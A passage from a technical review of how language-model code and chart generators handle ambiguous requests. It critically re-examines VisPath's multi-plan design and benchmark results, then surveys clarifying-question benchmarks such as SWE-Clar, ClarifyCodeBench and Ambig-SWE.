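Returning one chart with a note such as "This shows total revenue, not the average sale" takes less time to read, but leaves the user to request the alternative. Before writing any analysis code, the system in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) proposes two interpretations of each ambiguous phrase, explains how the choice could affect the analysis and asks the user to decide. An evaluation of its reports found that a model can identify an important choice and still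 fail to turn it into a clear question.

A selector saves the user from choosing, but it needs further evidence to identify the right version, as it does with repeated samples. If the user has mentioned that the North made 600 in January, the selector can run all three versions and keep the one that computes the total. Without such evidence, it can discard programs that crash and merge those that give the same result, but it has to guess among the rest. VisPath, the plotting system by Seo and colleagues, also generates several plans and returns a single chart.

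### Redundant, implausible and missing interpretations

Listed interpretations sometimes differ only in wording. For the request about horror films and thrillers, IntentRL listed five interpretations, but four of the descriptions meant the same thing. The queries for two of those four lacked brackets, and because SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, they applied the budget condition only to thrillers, which no description mentioned. A test that compares query results would find both intended answers in this list, but a user reading the descriptions wouldn't. Running the queries and merging those with identical results would leave three versions, one of which would always be empty because it requires a single genre entry to be both horror and thriller.

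Researchers have measured redundancy in general-purpose code, but mostly by comparing how the programs are written. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several answers in one response. On MBPP's beginner-level Python tasks, it wrote an average of 2.98 distinct programs per task with 235 tokens, compared with 2.09 programs and 512 tokens for independent samples from a conventionally trained model. When prompted for a list, the conventional model wrote only 1.93 distinct programs. But the tasks were unambiguous, and programs with different syntax trees counted as distinct even if they always returned the same output.

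In *Beyond pass@k* (2026), penalizing structurally similar code during training reduced repetition more than making the sampling more random did, as long as the training also rewarded correct programs. But structural similarity is a poor guide to interpretation. The programs for total and average sales have almost the same structure, though semantic clustering would separate them.

Models also add implausible interpretations, especially when the prompt sets a quota. A system that must propose exactly two interpretations of every phrase it flags has to invent one if the phrase has only one sensible meaning, and it can't propose a third when one exists. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. When Saparina and Lapata raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high, its recall on ambiguous SQL questions rose from 45.6% to 50.3%, but its precision fell from 53.2% to 45.7%. Requesting interpretations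 can also make answers to clear questions worse. The untrained Qwen3 4B found the right query for 58.3% of the clear SQL questions when the prompt requested only answers, but for 22.0% when it also requested interpretations.

A missing interpretation is harder to notice than an extra one. Even after training, IntentRL missed 17.6% of the right answers on Ambrosia and 33.1% on AmbiQT, and Step-Text2Vis missed about 20% of the valid charts. Real requests can be harder than these tests, where the model is given the database or table to use. In the chart benchmark by Lu and colleagues, the model must search 206 databases, so its list can miss the intended interpretation by starting from the wrong data. Some omissions are unavoidable, because no reasonable list would include an interpretation as unlikely as the odd-digits one in Yang, Hu and colleagues' example.

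A user who sees three well-labelled charts may assume that they cover every possibility and settle for the closest. Saparina and Lapata suggest presenting the interpretations as multiple-choice options and letting the user describe another if none fits. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses the requests from Ambrosia and nvBench 2.0 but lets the model reply with a question instead of a query or chart.

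## Exploring several interpretations of a plotting request: the VisPath experiments

VisPath lists several plans for a chart, writes a program for each and then merges the programs into one. Seo, Lee and colleagues built it for underspecified requests and introduced it in *VisPath* (February 2025, revised January 2026; later versions have the longer title *Automated Visualization Code Synthesis via Multi-Path Reasoning and Feedback-Driven Optimizations*). In their tests, it scored a few points higher than the best earlier system. It's less clear that the extra plans caused the gain, or that VisPath found the intended interpretation more often.

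### How VisPath works

Call the user's request Q and a description of the data D. VisPath has five steps, with K = 3 plans in the main experiments:

1. A language model writes all K plans in one response: R₁, …, R_K = plan(Q, D).
2. For each plan, a model reasons step by step and writes a program: Cᵢ = code(D, Rᵢ).
3. VisPath runs each program. The result Zᵢ is the chart if the program works, or the error message if it crashes.
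4. A vision-language model checks each result against the request and suggests changes: Fᵢ = feedback(Q, Cᵢ, Zᵢ).
5. A model reads all the programs and suggestions and writes one final program: C* = combine(Q, D, (C₁, F₁), …, (C_K, F_K)).

Each step receives only part of the information, which limits the mistakes it can correct. The feedback step gets the request, one program and its result, but not the data description or the other charts. If a chart shows average sales, the vision-language model can't compare it with a chart of total sales. The final step gets every program and suggestion, but not the charts.

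VisPath doesn't run the final program before returning it, so that program can crash even when all three candidates worked. VisPath also has no debugging loop. If a candidate crashes, its error message goes to the feedback step.

VisPath's planning prompt asks for "three distinct extended queries" that fit the data and keep the user's detailed instructions. It doesn't tell the model to look for decisions the request leaves open, and much of it concerns libraries, functions and parameters. Three plans that draw the same totals with different functions would satisfy it. In Saparina and Lapata's experiments, prompted models usually missed some interpretations even when the prompt asked for them directly, so VisPath's plans may often share an interpretation. The published scores are for the final charts and don't show how often the three plans differed in meaning.

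### The sales request with three plans

For "Plot monthly sales by region", D would list the three columns and explain that each row is one sale. The model might write these plans:

1. Add up the revenue by month and region, and draw one line per region.
2. Average the revenue by month and region, and draw grouped bars.
3. Add up the revenue by month and region, and draw an area chart with a panel for each region.

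The programs could be:

```python
groups = df.groupby([df["date"].dt.to_period("M"), "region"])["revenue"]

groups.sum().unstack().plot(kind="line")
groups.mean().unstack().plot(kind="bar")
groups.sum().unstack().plot(kind="area", subplots=True, layout=(1, 1))
```

The first two programs run, but with the earlier January data, different regions come out ahead in their charts. The third program crashes because `layout=(1, 1)` has room for only one panel and the two regions need two. The feedback step might suggest an axis label for the line chart, less crowded month labels for the bar chart, and `layout=(1, 2)` for the area chart. It is unlikely to flag the averages, since they fit the request.

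The final step's prompt tells the model to integrate "the best elements from all versions". It might return this:

```python
groups.sum().unstack().plot(kind="line", ylabel="Total revenue")
```

The final chart suits a manager who wanted totals but not a colleague who wanted averages, even though one of the three candidates showed averages. Neither of them learns that VisPath produced an alternative.

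Merging can also produce a chart that none of the plans described. If the final step puts the averages from the second program in a single-panel area chart, January's stack reaches a height of 700, which is meaningless. A system that picks one candidate and uses it unchanged can't make this mistake.

The extra plans help only if the final step keeps the right interpretation often enough. Suppose a single plan follows the intended interpretation 50% of the time, and at least one of three plans does so 80% of the time. To beat the single plan, the final step must keep the right interpretation in more than 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of those cases. When nothing in the request favours one interpretation, the model can only make its usual choice, which is probably the one a single plan would have followed.

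### MatPlotBench and the Qwen-Agent benchmark

Seo and colleagues tested VisPath on two sets of plotting tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues created the first, MatPlotBench, along with MatPlotAgent. They took 75 examples from the Matplotlib library's gallery and 25 from the gallery of Origin, a graphing program. GPT-4 turned the Matplotlib code into written requests, and GPT-4V, a version that reads images, did the same for the Origin charts. Because GPT-4 had memorised some of the Matplotlib examples, the researchers replaced the data in those examples.

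Two annotators then removed ambiguity from each request and added missing details, and three researchers checked that it described each element of the reference chart. MatPlotBench is therefore a poor test of how a model handles omissions. Seo and colleagues used what they call the benchmark's "simple instruction subset", which may leave more decisions open, but they don't report separate scores for the tasks that do.

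Each task has one reference chart. To check the Plot Score, Yang, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4V's ratings with people's. The correlation was 0.876 for charts by GPT-4 and 0.836 for charts by GPT-3.5, where 1 would be perfect. They calculated it separately for each model, so it shows that GPT-4V's ratings usually distinguish a model's better charts from its worse ones, but not that they can separate two systems whose averages are 2 or 3 points apart. Seo and colleagues also used a different judge, GPT-4o.

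The Qwen-Agent Code Interpreter benchmark has 295 tasks, of which 163 involve visualization. The judge receives the request and the chart, without a reference, and replies "right" if they are consistent and "wrong" if they aren't. A chart can therefore be marked right if it follows an unexpected but reasonable interpretation. But if a request didn't specify total or average sales, charts of either would count as right, whichever one the user wanted.

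### The lead over earlier systems

Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the programs, both at temperature 0.2. They compared VisPath with single-pass generation, which they call zero-shot, and with chain-of-thought, Chat2VIS and MatPlotAgent. Chat2VIS puts the request in a fixed template. MatPlotAgent, which they limited to three iterations, expands the request into one plan and revises the chart. The last three columns are percentages on the Qwen-Agent tasks.

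| Model | Method | Plot Score | Executable rate (%) | Average | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Zero-shot | 62.38 | 53 | 52.59 | 59.68 | 45.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chain-of-thought | 61.95 | 50 | 48.75 | 57.50 | 40.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat2VIS | 56.98 | 53 | 47.93 | 59.36 | 36.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | MatPlotAgent | 63.90 | 58 | 60.38 | 67.50 | 53.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | VisPath | 66.12 | 60 | 63.96 | 70.68 | 57.23 |
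| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Zero-shot | 55.00 | 54 | 60.58 | 68.97 | 52.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chain-of-thought | 53.56 | 61 | 51.95 | 40.00 | 63.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chat2VIS | 54.89 | 55 | 57.93 | 59.36 | 56.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MatPlotAgent | 56.31 | 58 | 64.56 | 77.62 | 51.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | VisPath | 59.37 | 63 | 68.98 | 80.79 | 57.17 |

Seo and colleagues emphasise a gain of up to 9.14 points in Plot Score, which is VisPath's lead over Chat2VIS with GPT-4o mini. Chat2VIS was the weakest method in that group. MatPlotAgent had the highest Plot Score among the earlier methods, and VisPath beat it by 2.22 points with GPT-4o mini and 3.06 with Gemini.

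The other headline figures also compare VisPath with weak baselines. The 10-point rise in executable rate is relative to chain-of-thought with GPT-4o mini. VisPath's lead over MatPlotAgent in executable rate was 2 points with GPT-4o mini and 5 with Gemini. The average improvement of up to 17% claimed in the abstract matches the 17.03-point gap between VisPath and chain-of-thought in the Qwen-Agent average with Gemini. VisPath's lead over MatPlotAgent in the same average was 3.58 points with GPT-4o mini and 4.42 with Gemini.

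VisPath beat MatPlotAgent on every measure with both models. Its only loss to any method was to chain-of-thought on the easy Qwen-Agent tasks with Gemini, and that may be a misprint. Every other row has a higher score on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so Seo and colleagues may have swapped the easy and hard scores, which would leave the average unchanged.

Chain-of-thought had a lower Plot Score, which measures how closely charts match the references, than zero-shot with both models. Its executable rate was also lower with GPT-4o mini, but with Gemini the rate rose from 54% to 61%. Whether chain-of-thought actually made Gemini's charts worse depends on how the average Plot Score treats programs that crashed.

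### Plot Scores that leave out failed programs

The judge is instructed to give a score of 0 when a program produces no chart. If only 60 of 100 programs run, the average score over the 100 tasks can therefore be at most 60. VisPath's executable rate with GPT-4o mini was 60%, but its Plot Score was 66.12. All five methods tested with GPT-4o mini have a Plot Score above their executable rate, which is impossible if failures count as 0.

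Most likely, the Plot Scores are averages over only the charts that rendered. In that case, multiplying each score by the executable rate gives an estimate of the average over all the tasks:

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| Chat2VIS | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| MatPlotAgent | 37.1 | 32.7 |
| VisPath | 39.7 | 37.4 |

VisPath still comes first, and its lead over MatPlotAgent grows to 2.6 points with GPT-4o mini and 4.7 with Gemini. But with Gemini, chain-of-thought now beats zero-shot by 3 points and ties with MatPlotAgent. These estimates depend on a guess about how Seo and colleagues calculated the averages, but a user who gets an error message instead of a chart would surely count that as a failure.

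A later experiment shows the same reversal without guesswork. In *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts*, Yang (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini on MatPlotBench and averaged two scores, one for resemblance to the reference and one for how well the chart met the request. Among charts that received both scores, chain-of-thought averaged 72.49 and a reproduction of MatPlotAgent averaged 71.56. When missing charts counted as 0, chain-of-thought dropped to 66.69 and MatPlotAgent stayed at 71.56, because MatPlotAgent produced a chart for all 100 tasks and chain-of-thought produced 93.

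### How the number of plans affects the scores

In the first version of the paper, Seo and colleagues reported results for two, three and four plans.

| Model | Plans (K) | Plot Score | Executable rate (%) | Qwen-Agent average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 64.02 | 58 | 61.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 66.12 | 60 | 63.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 64.68 | 62 | 58.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 56.59 | 56 | 65.86 |
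| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 59.37 | 61 | 68.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 54.60 | 54 | 65.46 |

Three plans did best on every measure except GPT-4o mini's executable rate. The revised version tests up to eight plans and reports diminishing returns beyond four. Seo and colleagues explain that two plans can miss part of what an ambiguous request means, while additional plans add less relevant interpretations and redundant chart elements.

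That is plausible, but it points to a weakness in the final step. Adding a fourth plan to the same three can't reduce coverage, because any plan that was right is still there. The score can fall only if the model writes worse plans when it has to write more, if the final step makes poorer use of a longer list, or by chance. The figures don't rule out chance, since the executable rate for Gemini with three plans is 61% in this table and 63% in the main results.

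VisPath's lead depends heavily on using three plans (K = 3). With two plans, its Plot Score was only 0.12 points higher than MatPlotAgent's with GPT-4o mini and 0.28 points higher with Gemini. With four plans and Gemini, it scored 54.60, below zero-shot's 55.00.

Seo and colleagues compared values of K on the same benchmarks they used for the main results. Picking the best of several settings this way tends to overstate performance, because the best setting may have scored highest partly by luck. Choosing K on one set of tasks and reporting results on another would be a fairer test.

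The leads are also small for a benchmark of 100 tasks. Yang compared two versions of a plotting agent on all of MatPlotBench with three models and got 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 3 points on either side of each estimated difference. VisPath's leads over MatPlotAgent, 2.22 and 3.06 points, are about that size. The intervals apply only roughly to VisPath, because Yang used a different scoring method, and they don't include variation between repeated runs of the same system.

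### What the plans achieve without visual feedback

To find out how much the plans contribute, Seo and colleagues ran VisPath without feedback on the charts. In this version, the final step combined the three programs directly.

| Model | Measure | VisPath without feedback | MatPlotAgent | Full VisPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Plot Score | 63.76 | 63.90 | 66.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | Executable rate (%) | 56 | 58 | 60 |
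| GPT-4o mini | Qwen-Agent average (%) | 58.00 | 60.38 | 63.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Plot Score | 55.28 | 56.31 | 59.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Executable rate (%) | 57 | 58 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-Agent average (%) | 64.03 | 64.56 | 68.98 |

The first version of the VisPath paper states that VisPath without feedback "significantly outperforms all baseline methods" and concludes that its strength comes largely from having several plans. The reported results contradict the first claim. Without feedback, VisPath scored below MatPlotAgent on all three measures with both models. With Gemini, its executable rate was also below chain-of-thought's 61%.

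This comparison is slightly unfair to the plans because MatPlotAgent uses visual feedback. Zero-shot doesn't, and VisPath without feedback scored higher than it in Plot Score, by 1.38 points with GPT-4o mini and 0.28 with Gemini. On the Qwen-Agent tasks, the lead was larger, at 5.41 and 3.45 points. The plans and the merging step together may therefore help somewhat, but adding visual feedback raised Plot Score more, by 2.36 points with GPT-4o mini and 4.09 with Gemini.

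Some of that improvement probably comes from fixing crashes, since feedback also raised the executable rate by 4 points with GPT-4o mini and 6 with Gemini. The revised paper adds an experiment in which the final step receives information on whether each program ran, but no comments on the chart. This separates the benefit of knowing which programs crashed from the benefit of inspecting the charts. Both benefits are possible even if all the plans follow the same interpretation.

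Visual feedback can also make a good chart worse. Yang tested a prompt instructing the vision-language model to describe the chart before proposing repairs and to keep the parts that are already correct. Using this prompt instead of MatPlotAgent's usual feedback raised the score for meeting the request by 8.41 points with Gemini 3 Flash. The gains with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1.18 and 0.62 points, which could easily be due to chance.

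In a closer look at 30 selected cases, 17 charts had become worse with the new prompt. Yang attributed 13 of these mainly to unnecessary or faulty edits, and three to misreading the chart. In one case, an attempt to fix a minor styling problem mentioned in the feedback broke a sunburst chart, which shows a hierarchy as rings.

Letting the system leave a chart unrevised didn't solve the problem. On the same 30 cases, this option raised the average score from 76.34 to 79.08 for the good charts that feedback had harmed. But it lowered the average from 74.80 to 63.38 for the poor charts that feedback had improved, because the system sometimes skipped necessary repairs. VisPath doesn't have this option, and its final step writes a new program for every request, even when one of the candidates was already right.

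### Cost and a missing comparison

With K plans, VisPath makes one model call for the plans, K for the programs, K for the feedback and one for the final program, or 2K + 2 in total. For K = 3, that is eight calls per task, slightly more than the average of 7.46 that Seo and colleagues counted for MatPlotAgent on MatPlotBench. The calls for different plans can run at the same time, so a user waits for four rounds of calls instead of eight.

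Zero-shot makes only one call. The experiments have no baseline that uses eight calls to generate single-pass programs and then select or merge the results, so the main table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from distinct plans and how much from extra attempts. The best control would keep VisPath's last three steps but replace the three plans with three samples from the original request. If that system did as well, the improvement would come from reviewing and revising several charts rather than from exploring different interpretations.

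VisPath might produce working programs more often if it ran its final program as a check and fell back on a working candidate when that program crashed. It writes three candidates, but its final program runs only 60% of the time. GPT-4o mini's zero-shot programs ran on 53% of the tasks, so if three attempts failed independently, at least one would run on 1 − 0.47³ ≈ 90% of the tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, so failures aren't independent and the real figure would be lower.

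The grading is another problem because GPT-4o judged every chart and also supplied feedback in some runs, which may have steered VisPath toward charts that GPT-4o rates highly. MatPlotAgent also revises its charts using feedback, so this objection applies more to the comparison with zero-shot than to the one with MatPlotAgent. Seo and colleagues acknowledge a separate limitation, that the feedback mostly checks the code and the picture against the request as a whole rather than assessing individual parts of the chart.

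The VisPath paper also describes its charts as "unmistakably aligned with the user's true objectives", but no users were asked. A small study could measure this alignment directly. People could write down what they want before submitting a short request, then judge whether the final chart or any of the three candidates matches it. Comparing their judgments of the final chart and the candidates would also show how often the final step discards the intended interpretation.

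### An outside test of VisPath

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested VisPath with newer models and got quite different results. Their paper, *CoDA*, presents a rival system of the same name. They also tested CoML4VIS, which calls the model once with a description of the data table. For each model, the table lists the percentage of programs that ran on MatPlotBench, followed by the overall score out of 100.

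| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatPlotAgent | 92 / 51.0 | 99 / 45.9 | 93 / 54.7 |
| VisPath | 73 / 44.2 | 95 / 43.5 | 57 / 44.2 |
| CoML4VIS | 99 / 62.6 | 99 / 57.2 | 99 / 65.2 |
| CoDA | 99 / 79.5 | 99 / 77.7 | 98 / 75.2 |

VisPath scored below MatPlotAgent with all three models, mostly because more of its programs crashed. That fits VisPath's design, which returns the final program without running it, while MatPlotAgent retries a program that crashes. Among the charts that rendered, VisPath's average score was higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.5 to 55.4) and Claude 4 Sonnet (77.5 to 58.8). Those averages may overstate VisPath's chart quality, because the programs that ran could have been for easier tasks.

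On the Qwen-Agent visualization tasks, the order was reversed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, VisPath scored 81.6 overall, CoML4VIS scored 79.1 using one call per task, and MatPlotAgent scored 65.0.

These figures also need some caution, because a separate table in Chen and colleagues' paper gives different MatPlotBench scores for the same methods with Gemini 2.5 Pro: 55.0 for MatPlotAgent, 38.0 for VisPath and 53.0 for CoML4VIS. CoML4VIS is 11.6 points ahead of MatPlotAgent in one table and 2 points behind in the other. The overall score normally equals the share of programs that ran multiplied by the average score of their charts. For VisPath, 75% of programs ran and the average was 37.3, so its overall score should be about 28, not 38.0. The lead over MatPlotAgent that Seo and colleagues report is smaller than these discrepancies.

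Chen and colleagues counted 7.0 calls and about 29,000 tokens per task for VisPath, compared with 15.4 calls and about 61,000 tokens for MatPlotAgent. CoML4VIS, the single-call method that beat VisPath on MatPlotBench, used about 6,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of VisPath's total.

CoDA itself scored highest by developing one design. It has separate agents for tasks such as summarising the data, choosing a chart type, finding example code and fixing errors, and it repeats the cycle if the chart doesn't meet a quality threshold. Without the search for example code, its overall score fell by 3.5 points, largely because more programs crashed. A system evidently doesn't need to explore several interpretations to score well on MatPlotBench, which makes sense because the benchmark's creators tried to leave only one interpretation of each request.

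### Newer models and later plotting systems

One of VisPath's advantages in 2025 was preventing crashes, but newer models leave little room for that improvement on MatPlotBench. Writing programs directly, GPT-5.4-mini produced 95 successful charts in Yang's test, while 53 of GPT-4o mini's programs ran in Seo and colleagues' test. Chain-of-thought barely raised the combined score, from 66.67 to 67.65 under one judge and from 72.23 to 72.31 under another.

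Generated code still crashes on harder tasks. In *PlotCraft* (2025), which tests complex charts, Claude 4.1 Opus passed 76.2% of the single-request tasks, GPT-5 passed 69.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 41.3%. *VisCoder2* (2025) introduced VisPlotBench, a broader collection of 888 tasks in eight languages. *PrismaCoder* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma 4 31B had an error rate of 6.1% on VisPlotBench's Python tasks before any special training.

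*PrismaCoder* also shows how much a score can depend on the judge. For the same Gemma charts on VisPlotBench's web-page tasks, GPT-4.1 gave an average task score of 78.8 and GPT-5.5 gave 64.2. On the Python tasks, the two judges' scores differed by only 2.2 points. The judges also ranked two trained versions of the model differently on the web-page tasks. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky unless the papers used the same judge.

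Other systems have continued to generate several charts, though not always to find out what a user meant. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) groups VisPath with nvAgent and AMACE, two systems that divide plotting work among several agents. *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (2026) describes a workflow that builds a collection of charts from data tables, drawing and checking each chart before writing questions about it. The workflow can keep every good chart because no user is waiting for a particular one.

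*Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) explores the options further. A model wrote 10 to 15 plotting programs for each of 116 questions, varying the data transformations and chart designs, so that the researchers could compare people's preferences with models'. If people and models often disagree, a system can't safely rely on a model to choose among charts for the user.

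Choosing one candidate would avoid VisPath's risky merging step. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) trained a model to judge the quality of charts and used it to re-rank the candidates in HAIChart, a system that recommends charts for a dataset. But charts of total and average sales can be equally clear and attractive, so judging quality can't determine which one the user needs.

*VisInteract* (2026) gets that information from the user. It instructs the model to explore the data, then confirm its plan or ask about an ambiguity before drawing the chart. If the user has commented on earlier charts, the model has to build on what scored well and avoid what scored badly. For the sales request, one answer from the user could settle whether to plot totals or averages, which VisPath's final step would have to guess.

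## Asking the user before or during coding

Drawing more samples shows more accurately what a model tends to write, but it adds no information about what a particular user wants, because the model generates every sample from the same request. In the earlier example, 70% of the people who type "Plot monthly sales by region" want totals, and a program that plots totals fails the other 30% however many samples the model draws. If the model asks "Total revenue or average sale?", it can give nearly all users the right chart.

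### When a question is worth the interruption

Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right, C the cost to the user of answering a question, and R the cost of reworking the program after a wrong guess. Guessing costs (1 − p) × R on average, so the model should ask when

C < (1 − p) × R

If answering a question takes 1 minute and rework takes 5, the model should ask when its confidence is below 80%. Its confidence for the sales request is 70%, so guessing leads to an average of 1.5 minutes of rework, which is longer than the 1 minute it takes to answer a question.

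This assumes that the user's answer resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only with probability s, and the model otherwise keeps its original guess, the condition becomes C < s × (1 − p) × R. With s at 50%, the threshold drops from 80% to 60%, and the model should plot totals without asking.

Some decisions in a request take much longer to redo than others. Changing a line chart to a bar chart takes seconds, so the model may as well pick one. But a manager who mistakes average sales for totals might put the wrong figures in a budget. If fixing that mistake would take an hour, asking a one-minute question saves time on average unless the model is more than about 98% sure of the answer. When there are only a few alternatives and each is quick to build, showing the user labelled versions can take less time than asking.

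### Why models misjudge when to ask

Applying the rule requires a decent estimate of p, which models often lack. ClarifyGPT uses disagreement among samples as a substitute, but that fails when all the samples make the same mistake.

Asking a model directly whether a request is ambiguous doesn't work well either. Yang, Hu and colleagues gave models the clear and ambiguous tasks in Orchid and asked whether each was ambiguous and, if so, why. GPT-4 graded the responses on a four-level scale: missing the ambiguity, noticing it, identifying the unclear phrase, and offering plausible interpretations or options. Its grades matched human judgments on 96% of a sample of 50.

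The table gives the results for lexical ambiguity, in percent. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that were ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous tasks that the model flagged. The last column is the sum of the top two levels.

| Tasks | Model | Precision | Recall | Identified the phrase or offered interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Claude 3.5 | 50.8 | 97.0 | 65.9 |
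| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-V3 | 55.4 | 78.0 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen-2.5-Coder | 51.8 | 87.8 | 59.2 |
| BigCodeBench, checked | GPT-4 | 47.4 | 79.3 | 34.1 |
| BigCodeBench, checked | Claude 3.5 | 49.7 | 97.6 | 27.5 |
| BigCodeBench, checked | DeepSeek-V3 | 50.5 | 89.0 | 34.2 |
| BigCodeBench, checked | Qwen-2.5-Coder | 55.9 | 89.6 | 32.9 |

Each ambiguous task has one clear original, so a model that flagged every task as ambiguous would have 50% precision and 100% recall. The HumanEval+ figures imply that Claude 3.5 came close to that, flagging about 94% of the clear tasks, while GPT-4 flagged about 64%. A model that asked a question every time it flagged a task would therefore waste a lot of the user's time.

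Yang, Hu and colleagues report that models rarely located more than 23% of the ambiguities. This figure understates the models' ability because it excludes responses that went on to offer interpretations, most of which had presumably identified the unclear phrase. Even with those included, the models located only about a third of the lexical ambiguities in BigCodeBench. A model that detects an ambiguity but can't locate it can do little more than ask the user for a general clarification.

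In this experiment, the models were prompted to look for ambiguity. When models are asked to write a program, they tend to make the opposite mistake and ask too few questions.

### Questioning a client before building software

The largest gains from asking come from SWE-Clar (October 2026), the benchmark of 100 freelance software projects by Li and colleagues. Each project has three stages:

1. The coding agent reads the client's incomplete request, inspects the supplied files and asks questions. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, with the full requirements in front of it, and a second copy checks each reply before the agent receives it. The agent decides when to stop.
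2. The agent builds the software without further help, and the project counts as a success only if every test passes.
3. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers questions about what the client wants. There are 512 of these across the 100 projects. Keeping this run separate prevents the questions from giving away requirements to the agent that writes the code.

| Model | Projects passing all tests (%) | Score for understanding requirements (%) | Cost per project |
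|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5 | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0 | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3 | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1 | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3 | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8 | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9 | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2 | $0.10 |

Asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate from 6% to 49% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 5% to 39%. Those gains closed 62% of the gap between Luna's pass rates with incomplete and complete requirements, and 52% of Flash's. The pass rates have margins of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain.

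Much of the remaining loss came from questions the agents never asked. By the time they stopped, the client had fully disclosed an average of 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. This average excludes unusually short and long conversations, and agents could work out some of the other requirements from the files. Agents also later got 3–6% of the fully disclosed requirements wrong and described another 2–15% incompletely.

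Some errors arose during coding. In one project, Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error for malformed historical data but return empty results for a valid empty history. But its code first converted the input to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program reported no error.

The agents had instructions to clarify important details, such as how the client would run the software. The results therefore show what asking questions can achieve when agents are told to ask, a more favourable situation than ordinary use.

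### Asking too few questions, or the wrong ones

In ClarifyCodeBench (July 2026), the model has to decide whether to ask questions. Annotators deleted details from programming problems and wrote a key question and its answer for each deleted detail. The model can ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, or write the program. GPT-4o checks whether each question matches a key question, and the model gets the answer if there is a match.

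Fang and colleagues score the questions with a measure called TKQR, which rewards asking key questions early:

TKQR = [h₁/log₂(2) + h₂/log₂(3) + … + hₙ/log₂(n + 1)] / [1/log₂(2) + … + 1/log₂(m + 1)]

Here n is the number of questions asked, hᵢ is 1 if question i is a new key question and 0 otherwise, and m is the smaller of n and the number of key questions. If a problem has two key questions, a model that asks an irrelevant question and then a key one scores 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. A model that asks one key question and stops scores a perfect 1, although it never asks about the other missing detail. TKQR therefore measures how well a model targets its questions more than whether it asks enough of them.

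The problems needed 1.65 key questions on average. The table shows how many questions each model asked. Only GPT-5 used reasoning.

| Model | Questions per problem | TKQR | Pass@1, incomplete description with questions allowed (%) | Pass@1, complete description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
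| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2 | 48.8 |

Gemini asked the most questions but scored 14 points lower than with a complete description, because many of its questions missed the deleted details. When a problem had one missing detail, the best model asked about it 30% of the time. When two were missing, no model found both more than 8% of the time, and when three were missing, models almost never found them all. Models were better at finding missing details about units and rounding than about tie-breaking rules or the order of updates, although some of these categories seem to contain only a few cases.

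Models were much better at using answers than at obtaining them. When Fang and colleagues supplied the key questions and their answers, models scored nearly as well as they did with complete descriptions. In this benchmark, however, a model that asks something the annotators didn't anticipate is told that there is no ambiguity on that point, even if the question was sensible.

### Getting an agent to ask about a bug report

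In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fix bugs in existing software. They took 500 real problem reports from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and had GPT-4o write a shorter, vaguer version of each. Six models worked from the full report, from the short one, or from the short one with a simulated user who could see the full report. In the last case, the prompt required the models to ask questions.

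Asking questions helped every model, by up to 74% relative to working from the short report alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate on full reports, compared with about 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. This comparison slightly favors asking questions, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned which files to change for only 9% of the reports, and it fixed 60% of those bugs and 38% of the others.

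Getting agents to ask only when necessary was harder. Without explicit prompting, they almost never asked. In a further experiment, the agent received either the full or the short report, and the prompt encouraged questions to a varying degree:

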